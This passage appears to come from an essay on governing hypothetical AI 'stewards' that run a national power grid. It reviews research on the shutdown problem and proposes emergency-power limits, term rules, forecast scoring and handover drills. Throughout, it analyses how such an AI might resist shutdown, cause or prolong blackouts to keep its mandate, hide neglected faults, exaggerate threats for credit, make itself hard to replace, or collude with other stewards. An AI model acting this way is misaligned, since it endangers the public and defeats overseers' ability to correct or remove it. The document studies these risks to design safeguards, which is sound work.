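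If the shutdown bonus is too small, the agent will accept losses to avoid being shut down. If it is too large, the agent may deliberately cause harm so that people shut it down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless proposes an AI that wants to be shut down, because such an AI would switch itself off if it escaped human control. The paper argues that the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. That danger seems more serious for a steward, because causing a blackout is an obvious way to get shut down.

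Even a bonus of the right size has flaws. Soares and colleagues proved that their agent would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the systems it builds also obey the shutdown command. An indifferent steward would likewise not want to make the grid brittle, but if correcting a faulty sensor's readings in its own software were one euro cheaper than sending a crew, it would choose the software correction every time. It also acts as if it will never lose its mandate, so it would see no use for a backup control room.

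The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". In one example, it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The bonus makes shutdown worth as much as the agent expects to get when the button stays unpressed, which is now 10, so the arm raises its expected value from 5 to 10. Similarly, a steward that couldn't dismiss itself might arrange in advance for a scandalous failure that would get it dismissed whenever a year was going badly. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the button might fix this flaw, but that the neglect of shutdown in new systems was harder to fix.

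Another approach is to train an agent to have no preference between any two futures in which it is shut down at different times, however good or bad they are (Thornley 2025, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*). The agent still has preferences between futures of the same length, so it can do useful work. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change when it is shut down. Since resisting shutdown almost always requires giving something up, the agent would not resist. Its patience then matters less than usual. Thornley's earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, more patient agents will give up more to manipulate a shutdown button, much as more patient stewards in Powell's model let a fault last longer.

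If "shutdown" meant the end of the mandate, a neutral steward that preferred fewer blackouts would repair slow faults, because all it could gain from a blackout would be a longer mandate. But neutrality also means that the risk of shutdown may not deter misconduct. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Theft makes shutdown 99% likely and honest work only 1%, so honest work brings in $100 on average and theft $3. The neutral agent still steals, because theft leaves it a dollar richer than honest work would, whether or not it is shut down.

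The threat of dismissal, the ministry's main hold over a steward in Powell's model, would therefore have no effect on a neutral steward. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is reasonable for offenses people notice, but less so for a slow fault nobody else knows about.

Neutrality also covers only the timing of shutdown. Thornley points out that a neutral robot can still take care not to get hit by a car, which is useful. By the same logic, a neutral steward might still cause a crisis to prevent a budget cut or win new powers, unless its designers made it neutral about those too. Like the indifferent steward, it could also accidentally make itself hard to remove. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a factory on top of its own off switch only because the site is convenient, and recommends having several ways to shut an agent down.

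Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to choose at random between the best short future and the best long one. They then tested the models on 500 new problems in which delaying shutdown would raise the expected score but lower the score for any given length. The average probability of choosing to influence shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama, a real reduction but still far from zero. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown in control problems where doing so was better at every length. All of these were written multiple-choice problems, and nobody has tried the method on a system that runs anything like a power grid.

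Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality carries a high "safety tax" in lost performance. If pressing a button lets an agent collect coins for longer, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it gives up by not pressing it. For a steward this tax seems fairly low, because prolonging its mandate is not part of its job. The tax might still matter in a storm, when a neutral steward would not try to persuade the ministry to wait a week before replacing it.

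Thorstad also doubts that such special training is necessary, because an agent that cares about what people want should take a request to shut down as a sign that carrying on would be harmful, and comply. Soares and colleagues had considered a related idea, an agent that is unsure what its goals should be, and found it insufficient. In their example, an agent that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The well-meaning steward that expects its successor to do worse presents a similar problem. It knows that the ministry wants it to go, but thinks the ministry is wrong. Thorstad's argument works best when the steward believes that the ministry knows something the steward doesn't.

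*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still described how to design an AI that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. A ministry that hired a steward now would therefore need rules that work even if the steward cares about its mandate. Chin lists some rules that restrict what the system can do, such as requiring a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the system agrees with the decision.

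### Who declares the emergency

In the Roman Republic, a dictator could take charge in an emergency but could not declare one himself. The consuls appointed him for at most six months, usually at the Senate's request, as the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino described in 2004.

The equivalent for a steward would be to have somebody else decide when it gets emergency powers, and to have those powers lapse on a fixed date. A grid can collapse in less than two minutes, so the steward would need standing permission to act alone for the first few hours. After that, an official who had seen independent measurements would have to declare an emergency. This would make causing a crisis less rewarding, because the steward could no longer turn a blackout into months of extra authority on its own. The rule would do much less if the official saw only the steward's data. Rome's limit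 on dictators' terms did not stop Julius Caesar from becoming dictator for life, so someone would also have to be strong enough to enforce the steward's time limit.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that each extension of emergency powers should require a larger majority in the legislature. Suppose a simple majority grants a steward emergency powers for two months, and successive two-month extensions require 60%, 70% and 80%. If 65% of members support the steward throughout, its powers end after four months. This is a good rule against strategic neglect, because a steward that merely let the crisis drag on would lose its powers.

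A steward could get around this rule by making the crisis worse before each vote. The rule could also end emergency powers before a real emergency is over, since a little over a fifth of the members could eventually block an extension. Both problems are smaller if a steward that loses its emergency powers returns to its ordinary mandate instead of being removed from the grid.

A genuine crisis may also happen when the ordinary mandate is due for renewal. If the ministry postpones the decision until the crisis is over, the steward has a reason to start one. If the ministry goes ahead, it may have to change operators during a blackout, and the minister will be judging the steward while it is still resolving the crisis.

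A better rule would automatically extend the steward's mandate by two months on the same terms, and the ministry would subtract those months from the next term if it renews the mandate. A steward that wins renewal then gains no time from the crisis, and one that loses gains two months on top of a five-year term, or about 3%. The ministry would base its renewal decision on the steward's record up to a date before the crisis. If the steward knew that date, it could stage a rescue just beforehand, so the ministry should draw the date by lot after the crisis.

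Limiting the number of terms would remove the gain from renewal. *A Theory of Political Entrenchment* (Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2012) models a political party that keeps its own voters poor, because poor voters need the income redistribution that only this party can credibly promise. This strategy, which is close to brittle design, occurs in the model only if the benefits of holding office are large enough. Term limits may discourage it by making future power worth less.

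Saint-Paul and colleagues note that in standard models of elections, term limits always do harm, because voters have to replace even politicians who behave well. A steward in its last term would gain nothing from a crisis, but it would also gain nothing from good work unless it cared about the grid for its own sake. A term limit would also do little if the next steward were a newer version of the same model with the same goals.

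### Credit for quiet years

If the ministry gives the steward credit for rescues, the steward gains from crises. The ministry could instead score the steward's forecasts. The Brier score, which overseers could use to detect neglect, also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who thinks an outage has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by saying 30%.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy works for weather forecasters because they cannot change the weather. An honest 30% forecast of rain has an expected score of 0.21, where zero is perfect. A steward could get a perfect score by forecasting an outage with certainty and then causing it. Forecasting no outage and repairing the fault would score equally well. To make the repair the better choice, the ministry would also have to penalize outages by more than the repair costs.

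Another option is to give credit for avoided losses. In the earlier example, a repair cost €5 million, and one unrepaired fault in five led to a blackout costing €300 million. An early repair avoids an expected loss of €60 million, so the steward would immediately earn a credit of €55 million, whether or not that fault would have led to a blackout. If it left the fault alone, it would earn nothing, and it would be charged the full €300 million if a blackout followed. A skilful rescue could reduce that charge but not turn it into a gain.

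The steward's easiest way to cheat would be to exaggerate the threat. If it persuaded the ministry that 60% of such faults led to blackouts, its credit for the same repair would rise to €175 million. The estimate therefore has to come from someone else, such as a rival model or an engineer who has seen how similar faults developed. The steward could also create faults to earn credit for repairing them. To prevent this, the ministry could limit credit to faults that outsiders had listed at the start of the term, although the steward would then have less reason to look for new ones.

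Neither kind of credit discourages brittle design, but handover milestones could. The mandate might require that human crews can run one region for a day by the end of year two and for a week by the end of year four, and that the residual supply index stays above 1. The steward would lose part of its budget if the crews failed. These milestones would also partly fix a flaw in utility indifference. An indifferent steward ignores what happens after its removal, but it will work toward a goal that is assessed before then. The steward could still train the crews only for the test, but random withdrawal drills would make that harder and keep the crews in practice between milestones.

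Several stewards would make each one easier to replace and give the ministry someone to ask about the others. They might also agree to keep quiet about each other's neglected faults. Suppose each of two stewards gains 1 per period from the other's silence, and would earn a single reward of 5 for reporting the other, after which the arrangement would end. Silence pays if

β / (1 − β) > 5

which is true for any β above about 0.83. At a β of 0.99, the reward would have to exceed 99, and a reward that large would tempt a steward to sabotage its neighbor's grid and then report it. It would probably be better to assign reviewers at random for each inspection, so that the same two stewards seldom have a chance to return a favor. Stewards from different developers would help too, because copies of one model could coordinate without exchanging a word.

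### Developers' own standards

AI developers have already written some rules like this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, or secretly hold back effort on its tasks. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, rules out self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources as goals in their own right.

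A steward that knowingly left a cheap repair undone would break Anthropic's rule about effort. It is harder to say whether brittle design breaks a rule, because a ministry that renews a steward every five years has authorized its power, even if it did so because nobody else could run the grid any longer. Asking whether people would endorse their reliance on reflection is a good test, but it suits a person who asks a chatbot for help better than a country whose engineers have lost their skills over 20 years. A ministry would probably have to write its own rule, such as requiring the steward to report any change that would make it harder to replace.

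### The cost of suspicion

All these rules can do harm if the ministry treats every crisis as a sign of guilt. Suppose a steward discovers a fault that it should have found a year earlier. If it reports the fault, the ministry will investigate and the steward will lose 2. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance of a blackout, in which case it will lose 8. The expected loss from silence is only 1.6, so the steward keeps quiet, even though it did not cause the fault.

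The ministry could solve this by setting the penalty for a prompt report below 1.6, or at zero. It could safely be this lenient, because a steward that wants a blackout gains nothing from reporting the fault that would cause it. The leniency should cover only faults that the steward reports before they do damage. Otherwise a steward could cause a blackout, confess, and still get credit for the rescue.

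Blame can also make a steward act too late. Suppose a steward can stop a growing overload by cutting power to one town, at a cost of €10 million, and a collapse of the whole grid would cost €300 million. The steward should cut the town off whenever the chance of a collapse is above 3.3%. If the ministry is so suspicious of dramatic interventions that it blames the steward for five times the actual damage of each one, the steward will wait until the chance reaches 16.7%, and most of the collapses it then fails to prevent will look like bad luck.

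A careful steward has little to show for its quiet years, and if a blackout happens, a suspicious ministry may conclude that the steward arranged it. Giving the steward credit for avoided losses helps with the quiet years, but only if the ministry believes the estimates of those losses.

False accusations would also be common. In the earlier example of seven crises before renewals, dismissing every steward with such a record would remove about five good ones for every bad one, and the replacements might be worse. With odds like these, a suspicious record justifies a withdrawal drill or an independent investigation, which do little harm to an innocent steward, but it does not justify dismissal.
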